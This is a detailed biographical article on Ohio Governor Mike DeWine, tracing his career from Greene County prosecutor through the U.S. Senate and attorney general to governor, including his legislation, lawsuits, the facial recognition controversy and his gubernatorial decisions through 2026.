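# Mike DeWine: career and public record, from Ohio prosecutor and U.S. senator to governor

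## From Greene County prosecutor to the U.S. Senate, 1973 to 2007

Richard Michael "Mike" DeWine is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has been governor of Ohio since January 2019. Born on January 5, 1947, in Springfield, Ohio, he spent his childhood in the nearby village of Yellow Springs, where his family ran a small agricultural business. He earned a degree in education from Miami University in 1969 and a law degree from Ohio Northern University in 1972, and has held public office for most of the time since. His second term ends in January 2027, when Amy Acton, the Democrat who won the November 2026 election, will succeed him.

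Most of the dates below come from the Biographical Directory of Congress, as reprinted in Infoplease's *Michael DeWINE, Congress, OH (1947)*.

- 1973–1975: assistant prosecuting attorney, Greene County
- 1977–1981: prosecuting attorney, Greene County
- 1981–1982: Ohio Senate
- 1983–1991: U.S. House of Representatives, Ohio's 7th district
- 1991–1994: lieutenant governor of Ohio
- 1995–2007: U.S. Senate
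- 2011–2019: Ohio attorney general
- 2019–2027: governor of Ohio

### What the Ohio offices can do

Ohio voters elect county prosecutors to four-year terms. These prosecutors bring criminal cases in the state's name, handle most criminal trials, and act as lawyers to county officials. The attorney general is the state's lawyer, and defends its laws and agencies in court, sues companies on the public's behalf (DeWine later used this power against drug companies), and runs the state crime laboratory. The governor appoints the heads of state agencies, proposes the budget, commands the Ohio National Guard, can pardon offenders or shorten their sentences, and signs or vetoes bills.

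Those bills have to come from the General Assembly, Ohio's legislature, which has a House of 99 members and a Senate of 33. A bill dies if it does not pass both chambers by the end of the two-year term. The governor can use a line-item veto to strike a spending provision from a budget bill and sign the rest. Legislators can override a veto with three-fifths of each chamber, or 60 votes in the House and 20 in the Senate. Republicans, DeWine's own party, have held at least that many seats in both chambers throughout his governorship.

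### County, statehouse and Congress

DeWine was elected Greene County prosecutor in 1976 and served one term. In 1980 he won a seat in the Ohio Senate, where he helped write the state's 1981 death penalty law. Bud Brown, the Republican who represented Ohio's 7th congressional district, retired in 1982. Brown and his father had held the seat for a combined 44 years, and winning the Republican nomination all but guaranteed winning the election. DeWine won the seat and was reelected three times, in 1986 without an opponent.

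In 1986 the House made DeWine one of its managers in the impeachment of Harry Claiborne, a federal judge in Nevada who refused to resign after a jury convicted him of filing false tax returns. Impeachment managers act as prosecutors, arguing the House's charges before the Senate, which tries the case. The Senate convicted Claiborne and removed him from the bench.

DeWine gave up his House seat in 1990 to run for governor, but found the Republican field crowded and instead joined George Voinovich's winning ticket as the candidate for lieutenant governor. An Ohio lieutenant governor has few duties beyond those the governor assigns, and Voinovich assigned DeWine the criminal justice agencies. In the U.S. Senate's *Tributes to Hon. Mike DeWine* (2007), a volume of farewell speeches, Voinovich recalled that DeWine's ties to law enforcement helped the state respond quickly when prisoners at Lucasville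 rioted on Easter Sunday 1993. Such speeches are meant to praise, and Voinovich understated the harm when he said the riot "could have been a tragedy," since nine prisoners and a guard died in it.

DeWine first ran for the U.S. Senate in 1992, against John Glenn, the former astronaut. His campaign asked, "What on earth has John Glenn done?" DeWine lost by about 51% to 42%. Two years later Ohio's other senator, Howard Metzenbaum, retired, and DeWine beat Metzenbaum's son-in-law, the lawyer Joel Hyatt, by 14 points as Republicans swept the state. In 2000 he won re-election over the businessman Ted Celeste, 59.9% to 35.9%.

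### Votes in the Senate

DeWine's best-known law is the Unborn Victims of Violence Act, which he sponsored in the Senate and President George W. Bush signed in 2004. It treats a fetus injured or killed during a federal crime against the mother as a second victim and makes that harm a separate offense. It exempts abortion, medical treatment and the woman's own conduct. Supporters of abortion rights feared that a law treating a fetus as a person at any stage of development would help to undermine those rights, so Senator Dianne Feinstein offered a version with the same penalties but only one victim, the pregnant woman. Her version failed by 49 votes to 50, and the Senate then passed DeWine's by 61 to 38.

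DeWine supported the president on Iraq. In October 2002 he was one of 77 senators who voted to authorize the war. OnTheIssues' *Mike DeWine on War & Peace* reproduces later remarks in which he argued against setting any date for withdrawal because insurgents would wait for it.

DeWine broke with his party on the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The Senate passed it by 65 to 31, and DeWine and Lincoln Chafee of Rhode Island were the only Republicans who voted no.

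Earlier that year DeWine had joined the Gang of 14, seven senators from each party who settled a fight over judicial nominees. Democrats, then in the minority, were blocking some of Bush's nominees with the filibuster, a refusal to end debate that takes 60 votes to overcome. Republican leaders threatened to abolish the filibuster for judicial nominees by simple majority. In the deal, the seven Democrats promised to filibuster only in "extraordinary circumstances" and the seven Republicans promised to oppose the rule change. Republicans held 55 seats, so their leaders could not reach a majority without the seven Republicans, and the remaining Democrats were too few to sustain a filibuster.

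### Children and police technology

As a senator, DeWine worked on child safety and technology, which were also the subjects of his requests to the General Assembly in 2026. In April 2003 he helped launch the Senate Caucus on Missing, Exploited and Runaway Children, which he co-chaired. The caucus, a group of interested members with no formal power over bills, worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse for reports of abduction and abuse. Its concerns included online child pornography and adults who solicit minors on the internet.

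In his farewell speech, DeWine also claimed credit for a 2003 law that removed the time limit for prosecuting child abductions and sex crimes, and that made people convicted of child pornography offenses sign up for sex-offender registries. Those provisions match parts of the PROTECT Act. The Congressional Research Service (2003) summarized the act as strengthening AMBER Alerts (public bulletins about abducted children) and federal criminal law on exploited children. The act also extended the federal ban on child pornography to computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. DeWine's proposals most likely became law as part of that larger act, which had many contributors.

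DeWine told the Senate that he and his wife, Fran, did their work for children in memory of their daughter Becky, who died in a car crash in 1993.

Doctors had long prescribed drugs for children that manufacturers had tested only on adults. DeWine worked with the Democrat Christopher Dodd on three laws to get more drugs tested in children, an account that Voinovich's tribute supports. The first two, in 1997 and 2002, gave companies six more months free of generic competition if they ran the pediatric studies the Food and Drug Administration asked for. The third, the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, allowed the agency to require such studies for many new drugs.

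DeWine's main technology law was the Crime Identification Technology Act. The U.S. Senate's *Crime Identification Technology Act of 1998* (1998) shows that he introduced the bill on April 30, 1998, with two Republicans and two Democrats. The Office of the Federal Register's *Public Law 105-251* (1998) gives October 9 of that year as the date it became law. Police, courts and prisons kept records in systems that could not exchange them, a problem the law was meant to address. Senator Patrick Leahy cited a 1997 shooting spree on the border of Vermont and New Hampshire, where officers had to park two cruisers side by side because the two states' radios could not communicate.

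According to Government Technology's *Bipartisan Congress Funds Technology Act*, the law authorized $250 million a year for five years in grants to state and local agencies. To receive a grant, a state had to plan how to share information statewide and contribute 10% itself. A fifth of the total was for forensic science. States could also use the grants to connect to the FBI's new fingerprint system, which would cut the time to identify a suspect from weeks to hours. DeWine told the magazine that "technology is the future of police work."

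Congress had to appropriate the authorized money separately each year. DeWine put the total at more than $500 million by the end of 2006, well under half of the $1.25 billion authorized. The act also had child-safety provisions, which outlasted the grants. Its second title, as listed in ProPublica's *S.2022*, included the Volunteers for Children Act, which opened national fingerprint checks to youth organizations that wanted to screen staff and volunteers.

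A related law, the DNA Analysis Backlog Elimination Act of 2000, funded laboratories to process a backlog of crime-scene samples. DeWine wrote it with Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, and later faced the same backlog as attorney general. The two men also took turns chairing the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, which can question companies about mergers and prices at public hearings but cannot block a merger.

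### September 11 and surveillance

DeWine was a member of the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks but did not lead it, as short biographies often claim he did. The Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight* (2022) traces the inquiry to an agreement between Senator Bob Graham and Representative Porter Goss, who chaired the two intelligence committees. The membership lists that the committees printed with their report include DeWine as one of 17 senators, and neither chairman nor vice chairman. The official Senate biography says he "helped lead" the investigation, which somewhat overstates his role.

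DeWine's *Additional Comments* (2002), appended to the report, made a set of proposals. The most consequential concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, which requires the government to get a warrant from a secret court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. The government had to show "probable cause" that the target was an agent of a foreign power, a term that includes terrorist groups. DeWine wanted to lower this standard to "reasonable suspicion," which is easier to meet. He cited the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom agents arrested weeks before the attacks. Officials doubted that they had probable cause and never asked the court for a warrant.

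DeWine wanted more scrutiny to accompany the lower standard. He asked for regular hearings on how the government used FISA, and suggested that Congress consider letting the court appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue against an application, since the target could not know about it. Congress adopted a form of that idea in 2015. He also wanted to apply the 1998 act's approach to intelligence, with one database for all the agencies in which each user would see only what their clearance allowed. For example, a Cincinnati detective who noticed something odd near city hall could search it, read the unclassified reports, and learn that classified ones existed.

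By 2006 he was prepared to go further. Bush had authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and e-mails without any warrant, and newspapers had revealed the program in December 2005. DeWine's Terrorist Surveillance Act would have given it a legal basis. The Office of Senator Mike DeWine, in *DeWine, Graham, Hagel & Snowe Introduce the Terrorist Surveillance Act of 2006* (2006), explained the procedure:

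1. The president could order surveillance of international communications for up to 45 days without a court, given probable cause that one party belonged to, or worked with, a terrorist organization.
2. After 45 days the attorney general had to review each target, and seek a FISA warrant wherever the evidence was sufficient for one.
3. Where it was not, surveillance could continue if the attorney general certified under oath to new congressional subcommittees that it was still necessary.

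The law would have expired after five years. DeWine said that it gave the president no "blank check." The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected in its letter *Re: The "Terrorist Surveillance Act of 2006"* that the bill would ratify an illegal program, require no judicial review and reduce the oversight that existing law demanded. The ACLU had the better argument on judicial review, because even by the sponsors' own summary, no judge would see the cases of the people against whom the government had the weakest evidence. The oversight question is closer, because the new subcommittees could have demanded details about any individual target, though apart from party leaders no other members of Congress would have had that role. The Senate never voted on the bill, and the last action recorded in ProPublica's *S.2455* came on September 13, 2006.

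### The 2006 defeat

Less than two months later DeWine lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, a Democratic congressman, by 56.2% to 43.8%. He received 905,644 fewer votes than in 2000.

Ohio Republicans had a very bad year in 2006. The Iraq war and President Bush were unpopular, and the state party had its own scandals. Governor Bob Taft had pleaded no contest to ethics charges in 2005, and Representative Bob Ney pleaded guilty to corruption in October 2006. In the U.S. Senate's tributes, Voinovich blamed DeWine's defeat on a "blizzard of political change" and said DeWine was not at fault. The Democrats' sweep of the state that fall partly supports his view.

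The national mood cannot fully explain DeWine's defeat, because only one Republican senator seeking reelection, Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania, did worse. DeWine's approval rating before the election was 38%. Two little-known challengers ran against him in the Republican primary, citing the Gang of 14 and his support for gun control, and together took 28% of the vote. So the votes that made him useful to Democrats in Washington cost him conservative support in Ohio without winning him enough other voters.

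DeWine outspent Brown, $15.5 million to $10.8 million, but ran into trouble with two of his advertisements. In July his campaign ran a television advertisement that showed the World Trade Center burning. After a reporter pointed out that the smoke was blowing the wrong way, the campaign admitted that the image was a still photograph with smoke added digitally. In October several stations dropped an advertisement that accused Brown of leaving a tax bill unpaid for 13 years, because state documents contradicted the claim. *The New York Times* reported that national Republicans by then expected DeWine to lose and were moving resources to other races. He carried Greene County by more than 10,000 votes but lost Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, by 186,000.

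## Ohio attorney general, 2011 to 2019

After leaving the Senate, DeWine taught government courses at three Ohio universities and joined a law firm. In 2009 he announced a run for attorney general against the Democratic incumbent, Richard Cordray. He won in November 2010 by 48% to 46%, and beat Cordray again in the 2018 election for governor. He won reelection much more easily in 2014, carrying 83 of Ohio's 88 counties against David Pepper, a Cincinnati Democrat who had attacked him over police use of facial recognition.

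County prosecutors handle most criminal cases, so the attorney general's lawyers usually take part only when a county asks for help or has a conflict of interest. The office has more influence through the Bureau of Criminal Investigation (BCI), the state's detective agency and crime laboratory, which tests evidence for local police free of charge.

### The crime laboratory and the rape kits

As a senator, DeWine had written a law to pay for clearing DNA backlogs. When he became attorney general in January 2011, BCI took an average of 125 days to return a DNA result. The Ohio Attorney General's Office reported in its *2012 AG Annual Report* that the average had fallen to 20 days by December 2012, even though police were sending in 34% more DNA evidence. It credited extra staff, automation and workflow changes. The average rose to about 25 days at the end of 2013, according to the office's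 *2013 AG Annual Report*, and fell to about 21 a year later.

A larger backlog was sitting in police storerooms. A rape kit goes through several steps before it can lead to a criminal charge:

1. A nurse or doctor collects swabs, hair and clothing from the victim and seals them in a kit, which the police keep as evidence.
2. Laboratory scientists look for cells that are not the victim's, extract the DNA and record how it varies at a fixed set of points. The resulting profile is a series of numbers that can identify a person.
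3. The laboratory enters the profile in CODIS, a national database system run by the FBI, which compares it with profiles from offenders, arrestees and other crime scenes. A match may supply a name, or show that one unknown man committed several crimes.
4. Detectives find the victim, confirm the match with a new sample from the suspect, and take the case to a prosecutor, who can ask a grand jury for an indictment.

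Thousands of sexual assault kits in Ohio had never been tested. In some cases prosecutors had dropped the charges, or police had concluded that the accusation was false. A commission DeWine appointed in 2011 recommended testing every kit connected to a probable crime. DeWine asked police departments to send in their kits voluntarily, and authorized ten new laboratory positions so that old cases would not delay current ones.

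By 2016, 294 agencies had sent 13,931 sexual assault kits, some from attacks as far back as 1971. BCI tested about 2,600 a year, according to WOSU (2018), a public broadcaster in Columbus. The office announced in *Ohio Attorney General Mike DeWine Announces Completion of Sexual Assault Kit Testing* (2018) that the kits had yielded 8,648 DNA profiles and 5,024 matches. Three hundred of the profiles each matched three to 18 cases, linking 300 people to 1,127 crimes.

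In Cuyahoga County, which had sent in more than a third of the kits, grand juries had indicted 656 people. The announcement mentioned prosecutions in several other counties but gave no statewide total beyond "hundreds." Cuyahoga had its own task force to follow up the matches, and its share of the indictments suggests that local investigation mattered about as much as the testing.

The program also helped change the law. The General Assembly now requires police to send a kit to a laboratory within 30 days if they believe a crime occurred. It also extended the time limit for prosecuting rape from 20 years to 25, with five more years if DNA identifies a suspect after that. DeWine had said he wanted no limit at all, the Associated Press reported in *Officials defend use of facial recognition analysis* (2013).

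In 2016 DeWine called for familial DNA searches in critical or serial crimes where public safety was at stake. When the database holds no exact match, these searches look for near matches, who may be relatives of the person police want. They can draw people into an investigation only because a family member is in the database. The office's *2018 Annual Report* describes a case in which a relative's DNA led police to a man they suspected of attacking three women in parks and on bike trails. Police arrested him 14 hours after the test results came in.

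### Crimes against children

DeWine began the Crimes Against Children Initiative in late 2011. It centered on a new BCI unit, which the Ohio Attorney General's Office planned to staff with 15 specialists. They would look for people who shared child pornography or approached minors online, and examine computers and phones for local police. The table combines figures from the annual reports for 2012 and 2013, the office's *2014 Calendar Year Annual Report* and its newsletter article *BCI yesterday and today* (2016).

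| Year | Cases | Search warrants | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 117 | 14 | 10 |
| 2013 | 125 | 30 | 22 |
| 2014 | 150 | 24 | 19 |
| 2015 | 178 | 63 | 35 |

The unit worked on another 161 cases in 2016, according to the office's *2016 Annual Report*. In 2013, 83 of its 125 cases concerned the distribution of child pornography over the internet, and 16 involved rape.

An online case could also lead investigators to children who were still in danger. In one, an investigator traced images to an internet address, and BCI searched the suspect's property. The files showed two girls who seemed to be from the area. Investigators found them in a neighboring county, and their mother admitted taking the pictures and sending them to the suspect. She was sentenced to 27 years in prison. The unit also ran undercover operations. A three-day operation in February 2018 targeted adults who arrange online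 to meet a child for sex, and ten men went to prison.

Phones were also central to the office's best-known prosecution. In 2012 two teenage boys raped a 16-year-old girl at a party in Steubenville, and other students passed around pictures and videos. BCI analyzed the images along with 1.2 million text messages and phone calls. The attorney general's prosecutors tried the case, and a judge found both boys delinquent, the juvenile equivalent of guilty. At DeWine's request, a grand jury then investigated what others had done and indicted six people, including school district leaders, on charges such as failing to report child abuse and tampering with evidence.

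### Suing the opioid companies

In May 2017 DeWine sued five groups of companies that made prescription opioids: Purdue Pharma, Endo, Teva, Johnson & Johnson and Allergan. The office's *2017 Annual Report* says the suit alleged that the companies had misled doctors and patients about the risks and benefits of using the drugs for chronic pain. DeWine argued that this violated Ohio's consumer protection law and amounted to a pattern of corrupt activity under the state's racketeering law. He also argued that it defrauded the state's Medicaid and workers' compensation programs, which had paid for many of the pills.

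DeWine also called the opioid companies' conduct a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health. Governments have traditionally used the doctrine against things like pollution and blocked roads. It suited the opioid cases because the state did not have to trace each addiction to a particular company's pills. The state could also ask the court to make the companies pay to repair the harm, on top of damages for what it had already spent.

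In February 2018 DeWine sued four drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health, McKesson and Miami-Luken, for negligence and public nuisance. Distributors ship drugs from manufacturers to pharmacies and must report and stop suspicious orders. The suit alleged that the four companies had oversupplied the state and let suspicious orders through.

Neither suit had reached a verdict when DeWine left office. His successor, Republican Dave Yost, settled with the three largest distributors in 2021 for up to $808 million over 18 years, as part of a national agreement. Johnson & Johnson, Teva and Allergan also settled, while Purdue and Endo filed for bankruptcy. The suits helped bring in settlement money without a ruling on whether DeWine's theories were correct.

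In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court rejected the nuisance theory in another case, which two counties had brought against pharmacy chains over opioids. It held that the state's product liability statute bars public nuisance claims over the sale of a product. The court did not rule on DeWine's consumer protection theory. The decision left it to the General Assembly to create broader liability, and in 2026 DeWine sought legislation that would let prosecutors pursue AI companies.

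In 2018 DeWine also sued Major League Soccer and the owner of the Columbus Crew, who was exploring moving the team out of the state. He used a law the General Assembly passed after the Cleveland Browns left for Baltimore in the 1990s, which required any team that had taken public money to give local buyers a chance to buy it before moving. Later in 2018 local investors agreed to take over the Crew and keep it in Columbus.

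### Two defeats in federal court

In 2015, DeWine sued over a temporary fee that the Affordable Care Act charged employers for each person their health plans covered. The fee was $63 in 2014 and $44 in 2015. DeWine argued that the federal government could not constitutionally collect it from state and local governments. A federal judge dismissed the suit in January 2016, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal.

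The other defeat changed the law nationwide. Ohio voters had banned same-sex marriage in the state constitution in 2004. Jim Obergefell and John Arthur, a Cincinnati couple, married in Maryland in 2013, when Arthur was terminally ill. They sued so that Arthur's death certificate would name Obergefell as his husband. DeWine's office defended the ban, arguing that each state's voters should decide the question. It lost in the trial court and won in the Sixth Circuit. In June 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state must allow and recognize same-sex marriages. (Richard Hodges was the director of Ohio's health department.)

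Defending state laws is part of the attorney general's job, but DeWine had some choice about whether to defend Ohio's ban on same-sex marriage. Kentucky's attorney general, Jack Conway, refused to appeal a ruling against his state's ban, in a case the Supreme Court decided together with Ohio's.

### Facial recognition

BCI runs the Ohio Law Enforcement Gateway, a website where police can search criminal records, vehicle registrations and other databases. In August 2012, BCI agreed with the Bureau of Motor Vehicles to add driver's license photos. According to the office's later review, *Facial-Recognition Inquiries*, there are more than 21 million of these photos, all from 2011 or earlier. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and facial-recognition software measures features such as the eyes, nose and jaw and returns up to 20 similar faces.

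The facial recognition system for Ohio police went live on June 6, 2013, without a public announcement. DeWine learned of the launch two weeks later, according to The World's *New report shows Ohio police secretly use facial recognition technology* (2013). The public found out in late August from *The Cincinnati Enquirer*. By then police had run 2,677 searches, none of which had led to a charge.

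In *About Face* (2013), the ACLU of Ohio objected that police no longer needed a name or address to look someone up, only a snapshot. It asked DeWine to shut down the facial recognition system until he had written rules, including ones that required a warrant or probable cause, limited data retention, and set up audits to catch abuse. Pepper complained in Ideastream Public Media's *Facial Recognition Draws Ugly Reactions* (2013) that DeWine had not given "the slightest thought" to privacy.

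DeWine conceded that he should have announced the program but defended the decision to start it. He told reporters that police had been able to look up license photos for decades, that the software was "a natural extension" of that, and that not using it would be a "dereliction of our duty." He added that misuse was already a felony and that he had not needed the General Assembly's approval. His comparison did not address the ACLU's main point, that police could now identify a stranger from a photograph alone. He had been more careful as a senator, when he paired his proposal for easier wiretap warrants with proposals for closer oversight.

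DeWine appointed an advisory group under two former Ohio Supreme Court justices but turned down the ACLU's request to join. When the group issued its report that October, he promised to carry out all its recommendations (Associated Press, 2013). The same day, the *Enquirer* revealed that 26,500 people had access, more than 350 of them outside Ohio.

The rules then became stricter in stages. By May 2014 only about 5,100 officers, chosen by the heads of their agencies, could run face searches, according to the office's *Facial recognition helps law enforcement gain ground* (2014). The office had also hired two auditors and introduced a training video. That August DeWine cut off users outside the state. Rules specific to facial recognition came only in July 2016, three years after the launch.

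*The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a report by the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, found that police could still search without any particular reason to suspect the person in the picture. The center also criticized Ohio for keeping its policy from the public. The Ohio Attorney General's Office responded by pointing to an advisory board with open meetings and published minutes, whose members by then included an ACLU representative. Of the 52 agencies the center studied, only BCI had a policy that expressly restricted using face recognition to track people engaged in protected speech.

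In August 2019, Yost's review found no misuse of the face database, but he restricted searches to a small number of BCI employees. A task force he appointed endorsed this restriction in its *Report & Recommendations* (2020) and proposed generally requiring police to have reasonable suspicion of a crime before a search. That standard is less strict than the one the ACLU had asked for in 2013 but stricter than DeWine's.

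### CyberOhio

DeWine launched CyberOhio in September 2016 to help businesses protect their data. It offered training for small companies, set up an advisory board of executives and security experts, and began exploring legislation.

The resulting law, the Ohio Data Protection Act, passed in 2018. It gives a business a legal defense when it is sued for failing to prevent a data breach, if it can prove that it followed a written security program based on a recognized standard, such as the federal government's Cybersecurity Framework. Following such a program is voluntary, and the defense covers negligence and similar claims but not breach of contract. DeWine's office helped create this way for businesses to limit their liability while he was asking courts to hold drug companies liable under broad existing laws.

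## Governor of Ohio since 2019

DeWine defeated Richard Cordray by 50.4% to 46.7% in November 2018 and took office on January 14, 2019. He won the 2022 Republican primary with only about 48% of the vote after Jim Renacci, a former congressman, and Joe Blystone, a farmer, ran against him and attacked his pandemic restrictions. That November he won 62.4% against Nan Whaley, the Democratic former mayor of Dayton.

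DeWine had a similar problem in the General Assembly, where Republicans could override his vetoes if enough of them agreed. He vetoed some of their bills, signed others he had criticized, and gave up on several of his own proposals.

### COVID-19

Ohio law gave the state health director "ultimate authority" over quarantine and isolation, so Amy Acton, a physician whom DeWine had appointed in February 2019, signed most of the early pandemic orders. DeWine wanted to slow the virus before hospitals filled up, and on March 12, 2020, when Ohio had five confirmed cases, he became the first governor to announce that all schools in a state would close. Acton's orders then closed restaurant dining rooms and, from March 23, required residents to stay at home except for essential purposes.

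The most disputed order closed polling places for the March 17 primary. DeWine had wanted to postpone the vote, but a judge refused the evening before. Acton then issued the order, citing a health emergency, and the Ohio Supreme Court declined to block it. The General Assembly later extended voting by mail until April 28.

DeWine's early decisions won national praise, but opposition in Ohio grew as the closures went on. Gym owners sued, and in May a Lake County judge ruled that Acton had exceeded her powers. Protesters gathered outside her house, and she resigned as director in June. DeWine sometimes backed down. In April he announced that shoppers would have to wear masks and dropped the requirement a day later, though he imposed a statewide mask order in July.

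Republican legislators objected that two officials had closed much of the economy without a vote. They passed Senate Bill 22, which let the General Assembly cancel health orders and ended any state of emergency after 90 days unless legislators extended it. DeWine vetoed the bill in March 2021, arguing that it was unconstitutional and would slow the response to the next emergency. Both chambers overrode his veto the next day, so later governors have less emergency power than he had in 2020.

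In May 2021 DeWine turned from orders to incentives and announced Vax-a-Million, a lottery with five $1 million prizes for vaccinated adults and college scholarships for vaccinated teenagers. Researchers disagree about whether it raised vaccination rates.

### Guns after Dayton

On August 4, 2019, a gunman killed nine people in a Dayton entertainment district in about half a minute before police shot him dead. At a vigil that night, the crowd drowned out DeWine with chants of "Do something!" Two days later he proposed 17 measures, including background checks for nearly all gun sales and a "red flag" procedure that would let a judge order police to take guns from a person who seemed dangerous.

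Neither idea had enough votes to pass, and by October DeWine had replaced both. Senate Bill 221, which contained his new plan, made background checks on private sales voluntary. Instead of a red flag procedure, it widened the existing law on involuntary hospital commitment to cover severe drug and alcohol dependence. Supporters of gun control called the bill too weak, many Republicans still opposed it, and the General Assembly never passed it.

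DeWine went on to sign a series of laws that loosened gun rules:

- Senate Bill 175 (January 2021) removed the duty to retreat before using deadly force in self-defense, in any place where a person may lawfully be.
- Senate Bill 215 (March 2022) let most adults aged 21 or over carry a concealed handgun without a permit.
- House Bill 99 (June 2022) let school boards arm staff who had up to 24 hours of training. The Ohio Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that existing law required more than 700 hours, or long police experience.
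- Senate Bill 58 (January 2025) barred mandatory liability insurance and fees for owning a gun, according to the Ohio Governor's Office's *Governor DeWine signs bills into law*.

DeWine said he signed the self-defense law in a spirit of cooperation with legislators but regretted that they had ignored his own proposals. They did not take up those proposals later, either. Whaley, who was mayor of Dayton at the time of the shooting, made DeWine's change of course an issue in the 2022 campaign.

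### House Bill 68

In December 2023 the General Assembly sent DeWine House Bill 68, which barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers, hormones or surgery for gender transition, with an exception for those already taking the drugs. The bill also barred transgender girls and women from female school and college sports teams.

DeWine visited children's hospitals and talked to families before deciding. He vetoed the bill on December 29, saying that parents should make these medical decisions with their doctors and that the government should not overrule them. The bill's sponsor, Representative Gary Click, argued that children could not give meaningful consent to treatments with lasting effects. Donald Trump said DeWine had fallen to the "Radical Left."

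DeWine tried to prevent an override by acting on his own. In January 2024 he issued an executive order banning gender-transition surgery for minors, which Ohio's children's hospitals said they did not perform. His administration also proposed treatment rules that applied to adults, but dropped them in February after transgender people and doctors objected that they would cut off care.

Despite the order, legislators overrode the veto, by 65 votes to 28 in the House and 24 to 8 in the Senate. In March 2025 a state appeals court ruled against the ban on puberty blockers and hormones, but the Ohio Supreme Court let the state keep enforcing it during an appeal. DeWine did sign a related law in November 2024 that requires students to use the school restrooms of their sex at birth.

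### The death penalty

DeWine, who helped write Ohio's 1981 death penalty law, has allowed no executions as governor. Ohio last executed a prisoner in July 2018, under Governor John Kasich. Soon after DeWine took office, a federal magistrate judge compared the effects of the state's lethal injection drugs to waterboarding, and DeWine postponed an execution while prison officials looked for alternatives.

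He then issued a reprieve each time an execution date approached, which delayed the execution but left the sentence in place. DeWine said drug companies objected to the use of their products in executions and might stop selling to Ohio altogether, which would deprive hospital patients and others who depend on state programs of drugs. For years he declined to give a moral reason for the reprieves.

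On June 16, 2026, DeWine called on the General Assembly to abolish the death penalty. He no longer believed it deterred murder, and said the moral justification for his earlier vote for it was gone. He also described the harm that decades of delay did to victims' families and the psychological toll on prison workers who took part in executions.

Supporters of capital punishment blame DeWine for part of that delay because his reprieves kept families waiting. House Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican, and Attorney General Dave Yost have said that legislators will not agree to abolition. More than 100 people are on Ohio's death row. DeWine does not need the legislature's approval to commute their sentences to life without parole, but he has not said whether he will commute any before he leaves office.

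### House Bill 6 and FirstEnergy

DeWine signed House Bill 6 on July 23, 2019, the day it passed. The law added a charge to electricity bills, mainly to give about $150 million a year to two nuclear plants on Lake Erie. It also subsidized two coal plants and weakened the state's requirements for renewable energy and efficiency. A year later federal agents arrested the House speaker, Larry Householder.

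FirstEnergy, the Akron utility whose subsidiary owned the nuclear plants, and its affiliates paid about $60 million to a nonprofit that Householder secretly controlled. He used the money to elect allies who made him speaker, to pass the bill, and to stop opponents from putting it to a referendum. In March 2023 a jury convicted Householder and Matt Borges, a former state Republican chairman, of racketeering conspiracy. The judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

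In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo in return for favorable official action. The payment came shortly before DeWine chose Randazzo to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, which regulates electricity companies. Randazzo pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges and died by suicide in April 2024, so no court ruled on his guilt. Prosecutors have also charged two former FirstEnergy executives, Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling, who pleaded not guilty.

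Nobody has charged DeWine. Democrats allege that FirstEnergy's money bought influence with him as well. Records that became public in 2024 show that the company gave $2.5 million to a group that supported his 2018 campaign, and he had dinner with Jones and Dowling that December. DeWine says he knew nothing of the bribery or the payment to Randazzo, and backed the bill to save jobs and a source of carbon-free power. The records show that FirstEnergy had access to DeWine and spent heavily to help elect him, but not that he traded an official act for the money.

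DeWine defended the policy after Householder's arrest, then called for its repeal a day later. He signed a repeal of the nuclear subsidies in March 2021. WYSU (2025), a public radio station in Youngstown, reported that the coal subsidies lasted until House Bill 15, which DeWine signed in May 2025.

### Abortion, redistricting and voting

In April 2019 DeWine signed Senate Bill 23, the "heartbeat" law, which banned most abortions once a doctor can detect cardiac activity, around six weeks into pregnancy. Some accounts call it House Bill 493, a 2016 bill from which Kasich struck a similar ban. The law had no exception for rape or incest. It took effect in June 2022, when the U.S. Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, but a judge blocked it that September. DeWine campaigned against the constitutional amendment that protects abortion rights, which voters approved in November 2023 with about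 57%.

As governor, DeWine sat on the commission that draws state legislative districts. In 2021 he said the commission could have produced a more clearly constitutional plan, but he voted for the one it had drawn. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected the commission's legislative maps five times for unfairly favoring Republicans, and twice rejected congressional maps, including one that DeWine had signed into law. The 2022 elections used rejected maps because time had run out. Voting-rights groups accused DeWine of breaking a 2018 promise to support a bipartisan process.

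He resisted his party more on voting rules, though not consistently. In 2023 he signed a broad set of restrictions and warned legislators that he probably would not accept more. AP's *Ohio governor 'reluctantly' signs bill eliminating grace period for late ballots* reports that he still signed another in December 2025, citing uncertainty over a pending court case about late ballots. In June 2026 he vetoed House Bill 472, which would have made most people who vote by mail send a copy of their photo ID. The League of Women Voters' *Gov. DeWine Vetos HB 472* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill "would not add any real security."

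### Intel, Anduril and data centers

DeWine's largest economic project has fallen well behind schedule. In January 2022 the chipmaker Intel announced that it would spend $20 billion on two factories in Licking County, northeast of Columbus, and employ 3,000 people. Ohio offered about $2 billion in incentives. Intel broke ground that September and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it delayed the opening of the first factory to 2030 or 2031, years after DeWine leaves office, and that July it said it would slow construction further because of weak demand.

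Anduril, a California company that makes military drones, chose a factory site near Rickenbacker International Airport, south of Columbus, in January 2025. It planned to spend about $1 billion, start production in 2026 and create 4,000 jobs by 2035.

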